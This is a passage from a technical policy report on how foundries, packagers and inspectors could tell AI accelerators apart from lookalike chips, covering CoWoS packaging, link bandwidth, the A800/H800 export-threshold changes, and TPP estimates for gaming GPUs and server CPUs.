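6. Machines solder each assembly to a package substrate, usually with a metal lid or a stiffening frame on top.

The order protects the expensive parts, because a faulty interposer costs much less than the processor and memory that would sit on it.

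An inspector also has a good opportunity between the second step and the last, when the wafer shows many copies of the whole product's layout. Once a lid is on, the inspector would need an X-ray to see the layout. The spacing of the fine contacts is visible only before the second step, because soldering hides them, though the larger bumps on the underside stay exposed.

### Silicon, organic wiring and bridges

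TSMC sells three versions of CoWoS, which differ in the material that carries the fine wiring. CoWoS-S uses an interposer made from a single piece of silicon. TSMC's *CoWoS* gives the interposer's maximum size as 3.3 times the reticle limit, or about 2,700 square mm. TSMC has to stitch several exposures together to print an interposer that large. Chip Scale Review (2023) reported that the yield loss at three times the reticle limit was high enough for TSMC to recommend a different version.

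CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper, in which wires can be as little as 4 micrometres apart. At that spacing, one layer has room for 2,000 wires along 8 mm of edge, slightly too few for an HBM4 stack. TSMC also places a ground wire between signal wires to reduce interference, so the data wires for one stack would take about three layers.

CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges with copper lines less than a micrometre wide to carry data between neighbouring chips, and coarser wiring in a moulded interposer to carry power and slower signals. TSMC can build larger packages with this design because it doesn't have to make one huge piece of silicon. TSMC's *2024 Annual Report* states that development has shifted to CoWoS-L.

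Intel's alternative, EMIB (embedded multi-die interconnect bridge), sets the silicon bridges directly into the package substrate and has no interposer. Intel used EMIB to connect HBM to its Data Center GPU Max, a processor for AI and scientific computing. A checklist that covered only interposers would miss such a package, though an inspector could still recognize it by the HBM stacks beside the processor. A definition that covered any wiring finer than an ordinary substrate can carry would include all four designs.

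### What a packager can see

A packager knows the interposer's area, which the industry gives in multiples of the reticle limit. These multiples are slightly imprecise, since TSMC counts a reticle as about 830 square mm in its annual report instead of the full 858.

The interposer's area limits what the package can contain. Two processor dies of 800 square mm each and eight HBM stacks of about 11 by 11 mm each take up about 2,570 square mm, so they barely fit on the largest CoWoS-S interposer. One such die with two stacks needs about 1,040 square mm, or 1.2 reticles. A threshold of two reticles would catch the larger product but miss the smaller one, which could still be an accelerator.

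The largest packages are growing quickly. TrendForce's *Wafer-Level Packaging Showdown* (2025) gave TSMC's largest package size in May 2025 as 3.5 reticles. Tom's Hardware reports that TSMC has since begun mass production at 5.5 reticles, about 4,700 square mm, with up to 12 HBM stacks. Few products other than accelerators could justify a package that large.

The arrangement of the chips is more informative than the area. In Nvidia's recent accelerators, two very large dies lie next to each other in the middle, with a row of four memory stacks along each side. A packager can recognise this pattern without knowing anything about the circuits, and a customer cannot hide it because the packager has to know exactly where each chip goes.

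Inspectors could also use packaging-line records to detect missing products. TSMC puts the yield of its 5.5-reticle packages above 98%, so the number of finished packages should nearly match the number it started. A shortfall of 10% would need an explanation. But a 2% loss on a million packages is still 20,000 packages, and inspectors would have to check that TSMC had scrapped them.

### Who uses CoWoS

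Almost all leading American AI chips, including Nvidia's last three generations and the custom chips of Amazon and Google, depend on CoWoS, according to IFP's *When Do More AI Chips for China Mean Fewer* (2026). Nvidia had booked 800,000–850,000 CoWoS wafers for 2026, more than half of TSMC's expected output. Capacity was so scarce that TSMC reportedly could not give Google all it had asked for. Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other packager can currently match TSMC's scale or yield, which they consider one reason monitoring production is feasible.

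To estimate how many accelerators a company can build from its wafer count, an inspector would also need the size of each interposer. If the interposers are square and the outer 3 mm of the wafer stays empty, a wafer holds 16 interposers of 2,700 square mm or 9 of 4,700 square mm. Nvidia's booking would then be enough for between 7 and 14 million packages, before any losses.

IFP's figures show how much CoWoS capacity the largest accelerator designer has booked, but not how many CoWoS packages contain something other than an accelerator. TSMC's list of past customers includes makers of programmable and networking chips. A place on the CoWoS line is still strong evidence that a chip is an accelerator, and an inspector could strengthen it by checking the package's size and layout.

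### Links between packages

Accelerators exchange data with one another over links that leave the package, while their connection to HBM stays inside it. Wires inside a package are short, so a designer can use thousands of them at moderate speed. Wires between packages are longer and take up more space, so a designer uses few of them and runs each much faster.

The circuit that does this is a serial transceiver, often called a SerDes (serialiser/deserialiser). It takes data that arrives on many wires inside the chip and sends the bits one after another over a single pair of wires. A matching circuit at the other end spreads them out again. One such channel in each direction makes up a lane, and the total bandwidth follows from the number of lanes and their speed:

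Bandwidth in GB/s = lanes × rate per lane in gigabits per second / 8 × 2

The 2 counts both directions. Nvidia's link is called NVLink. The H100 has 18 NVLinks of two lanes each, and each lane carries 100 gigabits per second:

36 × 100 / 8 × 2 = 900 GB/s

Each NVLink lane uses four signal contacts, two per direction, so 144 contacts carry the H100's 900 GB/s of NVLink traffic. One of its HBM stacks uses 1,024 data contacts to carry about 670 GB/s.

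Sources often differ by a factor of two on link speed because some count only one direction. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (2025), a paper on the hardware behind a Chinese language model, lists the same chip at 400 GB/s in one passage and 200 GB/s in another. Its figure of 900 GB/s for Nvidia's newer GB200 counts one direction, and is twice the H100's one-way speed.

Other companies have their own versions, such as AMD's Infinity Fabric. An analyst quoted by AI Business in 2022 said that all the major chip makers either had such a link or were developing one.

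Transceivers are fairly easy to find in a layout file. They form rows of identical blocks, usually near the edge of the die, and contain analogue circuits that look different from the surrounding logic. A specialist could count the lanes but would also need to know their speed, which has risen quickly. The GB200 has 36 lanes, the same number as the H100, and runs each at 200 gigabits per second. OIF (2022), an industry standards body, was already preparing specifications for 224 gigabits per second when the H100 was new.

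The layout also doesn't show how many lanes a customer can use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, writes that designers disabled interconnect channels as well as compute cores to make versions of their chips for China. A designer could also leave some lanes unconnected in the package substrate or on the circuit board. A packager or board maker could see that change, but the die would be unchanged.

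### The 600 GB/s threshold

The first US rule on AI chips, from October 2022, included link bandwidth in its definition. Entry 3A090 covered a chip only if it reached 4,800 on an early version of TPP and could exchange at least 600 GB/s with other chips, according to the Federal Register text. The 600 GB/s included all inputs and outputs in both directions, except connections to working memory.

Bandwidth alone would have been a poor test, because network equipment also moves a lot of data. Broadcom (2023) lists a router chip that handles 4.8 terabits per second, or 600 GB/s, and has two HBM stacks.

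The rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the bandwidth, so a limit that a buyer could remove with new software would not have exempted a chip. This explains why Nvidia stressed that nobody could reprogram the A800 to exceed the threshold. As with arithmetic speed, though, the Bureau of Industry and Security assumed that the highest rate in the manufacturer's manual or brochure was the true one.

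The A100 was only slightly above both limits. Nvidia could have lowered its arithmetic speed by 4% but reduced its link bandwidth instead. A Chinese distributor listed the resulting A800 at 400 GB/s, down from 600, according to a Reuters report carried by the Express Tribune. Nvidia said the A800 had gone into production in the third quarter of 2022, so it was ready within weeks of the rule at the latest. New masks and a new run of wafers would have taken months, which suggests Nvidia used the existing die.

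Nvidia gave up much less by reducing the H100's links than it would have by reducing its arithmetic speed, which was more than three times the limit. Nvidia announced the H800 in March 2023, and Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent were already using it, according to the South China Morning Post's *Nvidia tweaks flagship H100 chip for export to China as H800*.

The table adds the connection to the host computer, which also counted towards the 600 GB/s.

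| Chip | NVLink (GB/s) | Host connection (GB/s) | Total (GB/s) | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 600 | 64 | 664 | 4,992 |
| A800 | 400 | 64 | 464 | 4,992 |
| H100 | 900 | 128 | 1,028 | 15,824 |
| H800 | 400 | 128 | 528 | 15,824 |

Each NVLink on these chips carries 50 GB/s, so switching off 4 of the A100's 12 links and 10 of the H100's 18 would produce these reductions. Nvidia could have left one more link active on the H800 and stayed below the threshold.

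### Training on reduced links

DeepSeek, the company behind the hardware paper, trained its V3 model on 2,048 H800s, according to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024). Developers often split each matrix multiplication across several chips, which then have to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek avoided this technique in training because it was inefficient over the H800's slower links.

DeepSeek also equipped each server of eight chips with eight fast network cards and designed its V3 model around the remaining bottleneck, the network between servers. V3 contains many sub-networks called experts, and sends each token to eight of them. If those experts were on eight different servers, the chip holding the token would have to send it over the network eight times. DeepSeek therefore restricted each token to experts on at most four servers. The chip sends one copy to each server, where NVLink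 distributes it to the chips that need it. This works because even the reduced NVLink, at 200 GB/s in each direction, is four times as fast as a network card.

The reduced links therefore made more engineering work for DeepSeek and probably slowed training somewhat, but they didn't prevent it from training a large model. They may matter more when a model answers users. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* calculates that communication over the network cards would limit V3 to about 67 tokens per second for each user, compared with about 1,200 over the GB200's links. Both figures are theoretical maximums, and the lower one is for a network card, not the H800's own NVLink.

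### Why the Commerce Department dropped the test

The Commerce Department removed the bandwidth condition in October 2023, more than a year before DeepSeek published its results. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* cites public comments, recent technological developments and an analysis of how the earlier rule had affected national security. The rule in the Federal Register is more specific, stating that the Bureau had learned that some chips outside the controls could provide "nearly comparable AI model training capability" to those inside. The Bureau did not name the A800 and H800 in that passage, but they fit the description, and both came under the new rule because their TPP was above 4,800. In a reply to public comments in the same document, the Bureau said it had kept the bandwidth parameter, but the revised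 entry doesn't contain it.

The old test was weak partly because it covered only chips that met both conditions. A designer could avoid it by falling short on either one, and chose the one that customers would miss less. Nvidia could also make the change after the wafers were finished, so the foundry could not tell an H800 from an H100.

The Bureau still relies on TPP, although the H20 showed that it is configurable too. To get below the TPP limits, Nvidia had to give up 85% of the H100's speed on 16-bit numbers, whereas the H800 kept all of it. A configurable feature can therefore work as a legal test if reducing it removes the capability that the government wants to restrict. Reducing link bandwidth removed only part of that capability, because DeepSeek could make up for some of the lost bandwidth with network cards and better software.

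The Bureau could instead have counted every lane built into the die, active or not. The H800 would then still have counted as above 600 GB/s, and Nvidia would have needed a new chip design for China. A foundry could have checked the number of lanes in the layout file, but it would have had to trust the designer about the speed of each lane.

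## Other chips with large dies, interposers or HBM

Most chips have none of these markers. The Semiconductor Industry Association (2025), which represents American chip makers, told the Commerce Department that typical commercial chips fall far short of the US rules' criterion of 30 billion transistors with HBM. The association was arguing for lighter rules, but the claim is plausible because few products earn enough to pay for a near-reticle die or an interposer. The exceptions are mostly network chips, programmable chips, processors for scientific computing, large desktop processors and gaming graphics chips.

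### Network switches and routers

A switch chip receives data on many ports and forwards it to the right one. It does little arithmetic, but it needs a long die edge for its connections, so designers often make it very large.

Nvidia's NVLink Switch, which connects the Blackwell accelerators in a rack, has an area of 800 square mm, according to Converge Digest's *Think of NVIDIA Blackwell as a Platform with NVLink Switch* (2024). TSMC makes it on the 4NP process, which Nvidia also lists for the accelerators. A foundry worker would therefore see two designs near the reticle limit from the same customer on the same process, only one of which is an accelerator. The switch can do 3.6 trillion operations per second, which it uses to combine results as they pass through. Even if those were 64-bit operations, its total processing performance (TPP) would be only about 230.

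Transistor counts don't distinguish AI accelerators from network switch chips either. Nvidia's Spectrum-4 switch chip has 100 billion transistors (Wheeler, *Nvidia Reveals 51Tbps Ethernet Switch*), about as many as one of the two dies in a Blackwell accelerator.

The layout file would quickly distinguish a switch from an accelerator, because a switch has far more serial transceivers. Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 has 512 lanes at 100 gigabits per second each, according to The Next Platform's *The AI Datacenter Is Ravenous For 102.4 Tb/sec Ethernet Switch ASICs*. That is 12,800 GB/s counting both directions, 14 times the NVLink bandwidth of an H100. Fast links can be evidence of an accelerator, but a die with several hundred lanes is more likely to be a switch.

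Broadcom's Tomahawk 5 switch chip is a single die, which the company describes as "not reticule-limited" in Gazettabyte's *Broadcom samples the first 51.2-terabit switch chip*. Its successor, the Tomahawk 6, has a core die surrounded by transceiver chiplets, all made on a 3 nm process. One version has four chiplets of 128 lanes each. From above, the chiplets could be mistaken for memory stacks around a processor, though an X-ray would show that each is a single die. A very large package doesn't prove that a chip is an accelerator either, since Broadcom's product manager told Gazettabyte that no package on the market was close to the size the company needed for more than 1,000 lanes.

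Some router chips also have HBM. A router stores data while a congested connection clears, and the chip itself has too little room for a large buffer. Broadcom's Jericho 2, in production since 2019, therefore has 8 gigabytes of HBM, as The Next Platform's *Broadcom Stretches Switching Across Datacenters With Jericho 4* explains. The Jericho 4 combines HBM with 3 nm chiplets and has up to 256 lanes at 200 gigabits per second each. A packager who checked only for an advanced process, HBM and fast links would flag the Jericho 4 as an accelerator.

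The customer's name would not help much in distinguishing AI accelerators from other chips, because Broadcom also designs accelerators for other companies, including one with four compute dies and six HBM stacks in a CoWoS package, according to Wccftech's *Broadcom Unveils “Cutting-Edge” 3.5D XDSiP Technology*.

### Programmable, scientific and desktop chips

A field-programmable gate array (FPGA) is a chip whose circuits the buyer can reconfigure. FPGA makers used interposers before accelerator makers did. In 2011 Xilinx, now part of AMD, introduced the Virtex-7 2000T, which has four 28 nm dies side by side on a silicon interposer. Four smaller dies gave a better yield than one large die would have. The chip has no HBM, and its dies don't count towards the die area in the US performance density test because their process is too old.

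Later FPGAs look more like accelerators. AMD's Versal HBM and Altera's Agilex 7 M-Series have up to 32 gigabytes of HBM2E in two stacks. AMD connects the memory through an interposer, and Altera uses EMIB bridges. Buyers use such chips in network equipment and signal processing but can also configure them to run neural networks. An inspector can't infer the use from the hardware, because the buyer can reconfigure the chip repeatedly.

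Processors for scientific computing need HBM for the same reason accelerators do, since many simulations reuse each piece of data only a few times. Fujitsu's A64FX, designed for the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku, has a 7 nm die and four HBM2 stacks on an interposer. Its 48 cores can do about 3.4 trillion operations per second on 64-bit numbers, which gives a TPP of about 216, or 1.4% of an H100's.

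Intel's Xeon Max is harder to distinguish from an AI accelerator. It has four dies of about 400 square mm each, joined by EMIB bridges, and four HBM2E stacks. CSET writes that very few central processors (CPUs) contain HBM and cites Intel's line as an exception. The Xeon Max also has matrix engines, which raise its TPP to about 1,740 at its base clock of 1.9 GHz and 2,390 at 2.6 GHz. CSET notes that the Commerce Department has not said which clock speed exporters should use for a CPU. At either speed, the chip falls outside both tiers of the US controls because its four large dies keep its performance density below 1.6.

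Apple's M1 Ultra, a desktop processor from 2022, is laid out like a recent Nvidia accelerator. A silicon bridge connects two identical dies of about 430 square mm each, with memory along the sides. But the memory is LPDDR rather than HBM, and its connections are coarse enough for an ordinary substrate. A packager who treated any silicon bridge as a marker of an AI accelerator would flag the M1 Ultra, although its TPP is below 1,600.

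### Gaming graphics chips

Gaming chips are the hardest to distinguish from AI accelerators because they are good at the same arithmetic. Games use neural networks to sharpen images and generate extra frames, so Nvidia puts matrix engines in every current gaming chip. The RTX 5090, its flagship gaming card, has 680 of them on a 750 square mm die.

NVIDIA lists the peak speeds of its gaming cards in a white paper. The RTX 4090 can do 660.6 trillion dense operations per second on 8-bit numbers:

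660.6 × 8 = 5,285 TPP

The RTX 5090 does 838 trillion on 8-bit numbers and 1,676 trillion on 4-bit numbers. Both give a TPP of 6,704.

| Card | Die area (square mm) | SMs in use | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RTX 3090 | 628 | 82 | 2,278 | 3.6 |
| RTX 4090 | 609 | 128 | 5,285 | 8.7 |
| RTX 4090D (China) | 609 | 114 | 4,707 | 7.7 |
| RTX 5090 | 750 | 170 | 6,704 | 8.9 |
| RTX 5090D (China) | 750 | 170 | 4,750 | 6.3 |

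TPP overstates these cards' training performance. In the FP8 and FP16 formats (8-bit and 16-bit), they reach full speed only if they keep the running sums in 16 bits. With 32-bit sums, which are more common in training, they run at half that speed. The RTX 4090 then does 165 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, a sixth of the H100's 989 trillion, although its TPP is a third of the H100's. The US formula ignores the number of bits in the running sum. The RTX 5090 keeps its full speed on 4-bit numbers even with 32-bit sums, so its TPP doesn't depend on 16-bit sums.

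All five cards have a TPP above 1,600 and a performance density above 3.2, so each would fall in a controlled tier if Nvidia designed or marketed it for data centres. Nvidia sells them for gaming, so the controls cover only the RTX 4090 and 5090, whose TPP exceeds 4,800. Most of the range is well below that threshold, including the RTX 5080 at about 3,600.

Cards above 4,800 still face looser export rules than data-centre chips. CSET says that chips eligible for the NAC licence exception may need only an "expedited license" for China. An amendment in the Federal Register (2024) extended a second exception, ACA, to some transfers within China that don't require notifying the Bureau of Industry and Security.

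Nvidia also made Chinese versions just below the TPP threshold of 4,800. It lowered the RTX 4090D's TPP by using fewer SMs. Tom's Hardware's *'Clarified' US sanctions do not impact Nvidia RTX 4090D 'Dragon'* reports that the card was never fully locked and that owners could overclock it to the speed of an RTX 4090. Raising the clock by 2%, from 2,520 to 2,570 MHz, would bring the TPP to the threshold.

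The RTX 5090D has the same SM count, clock speeds and memory as the RTX 5090. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia cuts down the China-specific RTX 5090D AI TOPS performance*, Nvidia reduced only its AI speed, by 29%, and did not explain how. A tester could not tell the two cards apart by counting active SMs and reading the clock, and would have to run the matrix engines.

The die doesn't show which market a chip is for either. Chips and Cheese's *Blackwell* describes Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a professional card with the same die as the RTX 5090. It uses 188 SMs, compared with 170 in the RTX 5090, and has 96 gigabytes of memory instead of 32. At the RTX 5090's clock and rate per SM, its TPP would be about 7,400. The RTX 4090 also shares its die with the L40S, a data-centre card. The board maker is the first manufacturer that can physically tell the products apart, by the amount of memory on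 the board.

Even at that stage, a chip's intended market is a poor guide to its use. TweakTown's *NVIDIA's RTX 5090 cards are ending up in AI servers in bulk* (2026) reports that the cheapest American listings had passed $5,000, compared with a launch price of $1,999. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly halts GeForce RTX 5090 production* described a leak that Nvidia would reserve the die for professional and data-centre cards. According to *Is The GeForce RTX 5090 Really Discontinued?* (Lilly, 2026), Nvidia denied that it had discontinued the card but admitted that supply was tight. If a treaty covered hardware that buyers can repurpose for AI, the RTX 5090 would arguably not be a false positive.

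Today's gaming cards use graphics memory (GDDR), which distinguishes them from most accelerators. Memory type would not have distinguished them in 2015, when HBM first shipped in a gaming chip, AMD's Fiji. Fiji had a die of about 600 square mm and four HBM stacks on an interposer, but its total processing performance (TPP) was only about 275. The first data-centre processor with HBM, Nvidia's Tesla P100, followed in 2016, according to AI Frontiers.

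### Combining the markers

The table compares nine lookalikes with five AI accelerators. The links column shows whether a chip has more than 600 GB/s of bandwidth to other packages, not counting standard PCIe connections.

| Chip | Die over 600 square mm | 16 nm or newer | HBM stacks | Interposer or bridge | Links over 600 GB/s | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Lookalikes** | | | | | | |
| Nvidia NVLink Switch | Yes | Yes | 0 | No | Yes | Under 250 |
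| Broadcom Tomahawk 5 | Unknown | Yes | 0 | No | Yes | — |
| Broadcom Jericho 4 | Unknown | Yes | Unknown number | Yes | Yes | — |
| Virtex-7 2000T | No | No | 0 | Yes | No | — |
| AMD Versal HBM | Unknown | Yes | 2 | Yes | Yes | — |
| Fujitsu A64FX | No | Yes | 4 | Yes | No | 216 |
| Intel Xeon Max | No | Yes | 4 | Yes | No | 1,740–2,390 |
| Apple M1 Ultra | No | Yes | 0 | Yes | No | Under 1,600 |
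| Nvidia RTX 5090 | Yes | Yes | 0 | No | No | 6,704 |
| **AI accelerators** | | | | | | |
| Nvidia L40S | Yes | Yes | 0 | No | No | About 5,900 |
| Nvidia H100 | Yes | Yes | 5 | Yes | Yes | 15,824 |
| Nvidia H20 | Yes | Yes | 6 | Yes | Yes | 2,368 |
| Nvidia B300 | Yes | Yes | 8 | Yes | Yes | 60,000 |
| AMD MI355X | No | Yes | 8 | Yes | Yes | About 60,000 |

The B300's TPP is based on the 15 quadrillion dense 4-bit operations per second that NVIDIA (2025) lists. The MI355X's is based on its 6-bit speed of about 10 quadrillion operations per second, which gives a higher TPP than the 40,000 from its 16-bit speed.

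An inspector could turn these columns into rules. The ranges below allow for the unknown entries.

| Rule | Lookalikes flagged (of 9) | Accelerators missed (of 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 16 nm or newer | 8 | None |
| Interposer or bridge | 6 | L40S |
| Die over 600 square mm | 2–5 | MI355X |
| HBM | 4 | L40S |
| HBM and links over 600 GB/s | 2 | L40S |
| HBM and die over 600 square mm | 0–2 | L40S, MI355X |
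| Five or more HBM stacks | 0–1 | L40S |
| HBM or die over 600 square mm | 6–7 | None |

Requiring both a large die and HBM removes most of the false positives but misses the MI355X, one of the most powerful chips in the table. Counting HBM stacks works better. A threshold of five excludes the scientific processors, which have four, and the FPGA, which has two, but it would also have missed Nvidia's V100, an older accelerator with four. The right threshold will change as memory gets faster, and four of the fastest HBM3E stacks can already match the bandwidth of the six in an H200.

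No combination of these five markers can flag the L40S without also flagging the RTX 5090, because the two have the same entries in every column except TPP. A regulator has to either accept gaming cards as false positives or leave board makers and sellers to identify some data-centre cards.

The broadest useful rule flags any chip with HBM or a large die, and it catches all five accelerators. If a specialist then checked the layout of each flagged chip for matrix engines, only the RTX 5090 and the Xeon Max would remain as false positives. This check would require design files, which foundries may not be allowed to analyse.

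### How many lookalikes an inspector would meet

The number of products is a poor measure of inspectors' workload, because some sell in the millions and others in the thousands. Makers rarely publish shipment figures, but one can estimate shipments of network chips from the design of data centres.

A Blackwell rack connects 72 accelerators, each with 1,800 GB/s of NVLink bandwidth, for a total of 129,600 GB/s. Each NVLink Switch chip provides 7,200 GB/s, according to Converge Digest, so a rack needs 18 of them. Each accelerator has two near-reticle dies and each switch chip has one, so the rack contains 144 near-reticle accelerator dies and 18 near-reticle switch dies. If a foundry flagged every near-reticle die made for these racks as an accelerator die, about 11% of the flags would be wrong.

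Ethernet switch chips are less common than AI accelerators. A Tomahawk 6 switch chip can provide 512 ports at 200 gigabits per second each. In the two-tier network that The Next Platform describes, 131,072 accelerators with one port each would need 512 switches in the first tier and 256 in the second. Giving each accelerator 800 gigabits per second would take four such networks, with a total of 3,072 switches, or about one for every 43 accelerators.

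Routers with HBM are rarer still. The Next Platform describes a network of 4,500 Jericho 4 router chips for connecting data centres, and Broadcom recommends the chip to companies with a million accelerators spread over several sites. If one such network served a million accelerators, it would have one router chip for about every 220 accelerators.

| Network chip | Number per million accelerators |
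|---|---|
| NVLink Switch, if all are in 72-accelerator racks | 250,000 |
| Tomahawk 6, at 800 gigabits per second each | about 23,400 |
| Jericho 4, in the example above | 4,500 |

Wrongly flagging these chips would do fairly little harm. Most of them go to the same data centres as the accelerators, so a treaty's monitors could include them in the same guarded shipments. A foundry could also clear each design once and recognise it afterwards by its masks.

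Scientific processors cause few false positives, and they do so at irregular intervals. Fugaku has 158,976 A64FX chips, and Aurora, an American supercomputer, has 21,248 Xeon Max chips. Each machine was a single large purchase, and together their chips amount to less than 3% of the 7 million packages that, at a low estimate, Nvidia's CoWoS booking for 2026 could supply. Shipments of FPGAs with HBM are harder to estimate, so the false positive rate of HBM as a marker remains uncertain.

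Gaming cards would create the most work for inspectors. Manufacturers ship tens of millions of desktop graphics cards a year, most with much smaller dies than the RTX 5090's. If 2% of 30 million cards had a die that large, inspectors would have to follow 600,000 cards a year through shops and PC builders to individual homes. Exempting these cards would leave their computing power untracked. By total processing performance (TPP), 600,000 RTX 5090s equal about 254,000 H100s, and 38 of them in one room would exceed the limit of 16 H100-equivalents in the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues.

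## Matrix engines in CPUs, phones and combined processors

Searching a layout for matrix engines works well as a second check on chips that already have HBM or a large die. On its own, it would flag far too many chips, because server CPUs, laptops and phones now contain matrix engines too.

### How a matrix engine works

Suppose a processor has to multiply a matrix with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4) by a matrix with rows (5, 6) and (7, 8). The top-left entry of the result is 1 × 5 + 2 × 7 = 19, and computing all four entries takes eight multiplications.

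A matrix engine can multiply every number in the first column of the left grid, (1, 3), by every number in the first row of the right grid, (5, 6), at once. That gives the rows (5, 6) and (15, 18). It does the same with (2, 4) and (7, 8), which gives (14, 16) and (28, 32), then adds the two results to get (19, 22) and (43, 50).

The engine still does eight multiplications, but it reads each number only once. Larger grids save more reads. With 16 numbers on each side, one step reads 32 numbers and does 256 multiplications, so the chip uses much less time and energy to move data.

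Intel's version, Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), is a block inside each core of many of its Xeon server CPUs. According to Intel, it consists of eight 1-kilobyte registers, called tiles, and a multiplier attached to them. The multiplier has a single operation, which multiplies two tiles and adds the result to a third, according to WikiChip Fuse's *The x86 Advanced Matrix Extension (AMX) Brings Matrix Operations*. With 8-bit numbers, a full-size operation multiplies a 16 by 64 grid by a 64 by 16 grid, which takes 32,768 multiplications and additions. Intel's *Performance Index* (2026) gives AMX a peak of 2,048 multiplications and additions per core per cycle, so the full operation takes at least 16 cycles. The core's vector units, which multiply rows of numbers pair by pair, do 256 per cycle and would need 128 cycles.

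### Why designers add them to ordinary processors

A CPU with its own matrix engine doesn't have to send data to a separate accelerator and wait for the result. Tom's Hardware's *Intel and AMD's new ACE CPU extensions* explains that this delay matters most for small models and single users. Some computers also have no accelerator. CSET adds that software for a CPU is easier to write. It found that Alibaba Cloud was advertising Xeons as an alternative to AI chips for running trained models, and that Naver, a South Korean cloud company, was replacing Nvidia processors with Xeons for some applications.

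Intel and AMD have agreed on a common successor to AMX called AI Compute Extensions (ACE). AMD wrote in October 2025 that ACE would cover devices from laptops to data-centre servers. HWCooling's *x86 ACE Instructions* links it to AMD's future Zen 7 cores.

ACE may be hard to find in a layout. xpu.pub's *Matrix Multiplication Comes to x86* (2026) puts an AMX unit at 12% of the area of a core and its nearest caches, with tile registers taking up about a quarter of the unit. ACE should add only about 3%. One ACE instruction does 1,024 multiply-accumulates on 8-bit numbers, and designers can build the hardware to do them all at once or one row at a time. The slower version needs only 64 multipliers, which the core's vector units may already have. A specialist might then find extra registers but no separate matrix engine, and the chip's list of supported instructions would be the same for both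 versions.

Arm's equivalent is the Scalable Matrix Extension (SME), and IBM has matrix units in its Power processors. xpu.pub considers their approach better because several cores share one unit, which a single core would seldom keep busy. An inspector therefore can't work out the number of units from the number of cores. If four cores share a unit, multiplying the unit's speed by the number of cores would overstate the chip's total processing performance (TPP) fourfold.

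Phones and PCs often also have a neural processing unit (NPU), a separate block that runs AI models using less power than the CPU would.

### CPUs under the export controls

Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Should Clarify Whether Chip Controls Apply to AI-Capable CPUs, Researchers Say* (August 2024) describes a study by CSET researchers Jacob Feldgoise, Hanna Dohmen and Brian Love of how many CPUs the US controls cover. The researchers think the Bureau of Industry and Security probably didn't mean to cover any, or didn't expect CPUs to become fast enough to be covered for some years. The Bureau left CPUs out of its examples for the AI chip entry but included them in the examples for a weaker control that it updated at the same time. A CPU that meets the thresholds still needs a licence.

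CSET had analysed more than 900 products by then, including licensed designs and circuit boards as well as chips. Among the CPUs, it found four that might need a full licence for China: three versions of Tachyum's Prodigy, and Tesla's D1. Another 13, all Intel Xeons for data centres, appeared to fall in the lighter tier, where an expedited licence may be enough. The D1 is unusual in this group because Tesla designed it to train AI models.

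For the Prodigy and the D1, the researchers used the designers' published processing speeds. Most CPU makers publish no such figure, so the researchers calculated the other speeds by multiplying the number of cores, the operations per core per cycle and the clock speed. They used the "all-core boost" clock, which is the advertised speed with every core busy, or the base clock if the maker listed no other clock speed.

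A CPU can reach the threshold without a very large matrix engine if it has many fast cores. Tachyum's *T16120 HS* lists a Prodigy with 120 cores at 5.7 GHz. At that speed, each core would need to do only about 880 8-bit operations per cycle, less than half of what AMX does, for the chip to reach a TPP of 4,800.

CSET warned that HBM is a poor way to identify such chips. The Bureau had told foundries to investigate designs that combined HBM with a high transistor count, but few CPUs have HBM, so a foundry could follow the guidance and still make a controlled CPU for a prohibited customer. CSET recommended a warning sign that doesn't depend on HBM, and official guidance on how to calculate a CPU's speed. It also suggested restricting licences for core designs, because nearly all CPU designers depend on Intel, AMD, Arm or a supplier of designs based on RISC-V, an open alternative.

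It was less certain that the Bureau should control CPUs at all. An exemption would give Chinese companies more chips for running models and free their scarce accelerators for training. But controls could push Chinese buyers towards domestic CPU designers and reduce American designers' revenue. Intel, for example, earned 27% of its 2023 revenue in China.

### The TPP of a current server CPU

CPU makers still publish export figures that use an older measure. Intel's export page, last reviewed in September 2026, describes its metrics as gigaflops and adjusted peak performance (APP). AMD (2026) gives only APP for its server CPUs. APP is based on 64-bit arithmetic, which AMX doesn't do, so it can't be converted into TPP. AMD (2026) also mislabels the values for its PC chips as "millions of Weighted Teraflops", which would make them a million times too high.

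An inspector would therefore have to calculate TPP as CSET did. Intel's flagship Xeon 6980P has 128 cores, according to Phoronix's *Intel Xeon 6980P "Granite Rapids" Linux Benchmarks*. If each core has the AMX rate that Intel published for the first generation, the TPP at the base clock of 2.0 GHz is:

128 cores × 2,048 operations × 2.0 billion cycles per second × 8 bits = 4,194 trillion, or a TPP of 4,194

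Intel's rate already includes the factor of 2 in the legal formula. The TPP is the same for 16-bit numbers, because AMX does half as many operations on them.

The result depends heavily on the clock speed. The 6980P passes 4,800 at about 2.29 GHz, and it runs at 3.2 GHz with all cores busy and can briefly reach 3.9 GHz. But processors often run slower when using AMX because it draws so much power. KitGuru's *Intel's new Xeon 600 processors confirmed to clock up to 4.9GHz* gives separate AMX clock speeds for the 86-core Xeon 698X, a workstation CPU from the same generation.

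| CPU | Clock | GHz | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xeon 6980P | Base | 2.0 | 4,194 |
| Xeon 6980P | All cores | 3.2 | 6,711 |
| Xeon 6980P | Maximum | 3.9 | 8,179 |
| Xeon 698X | AMX base | 1.1 | 1,550 |
| Xeon 698X | AMX, all cores | 2.0 | 2,818 |
| Xeon 698X | AMX maximum | 4.2 | 5,918 |

CSET's method would put the 6980P in the stricter tier with a TPP of 6,711, which is probably too high. The 698X runs AMX on all cores at two thirds of its ordinary all-core speed. At the same ratio, the 6980P would run at about 2.13 GHz and have a TPP of 4,470. That would put it in the lower tier, unless its logic dies totalled more than about 2,800 square mm, which would bring its performance density below 1.6. The legal text specifies the maximum rate theoretically possible, which supports a higher figure, but no source gives a clock speed at which all 128 cores could sustain AMX.

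The owner may also be able to change the clock speed. SkatterBencher (2026) reports that Intel leaves all its 64- and 86-core workstation versions unlocked for overclocking. A 698X would reach 4,800 if its owner could run AMX on every core at 3.4 GHz, which would take a lot of power and cooling.

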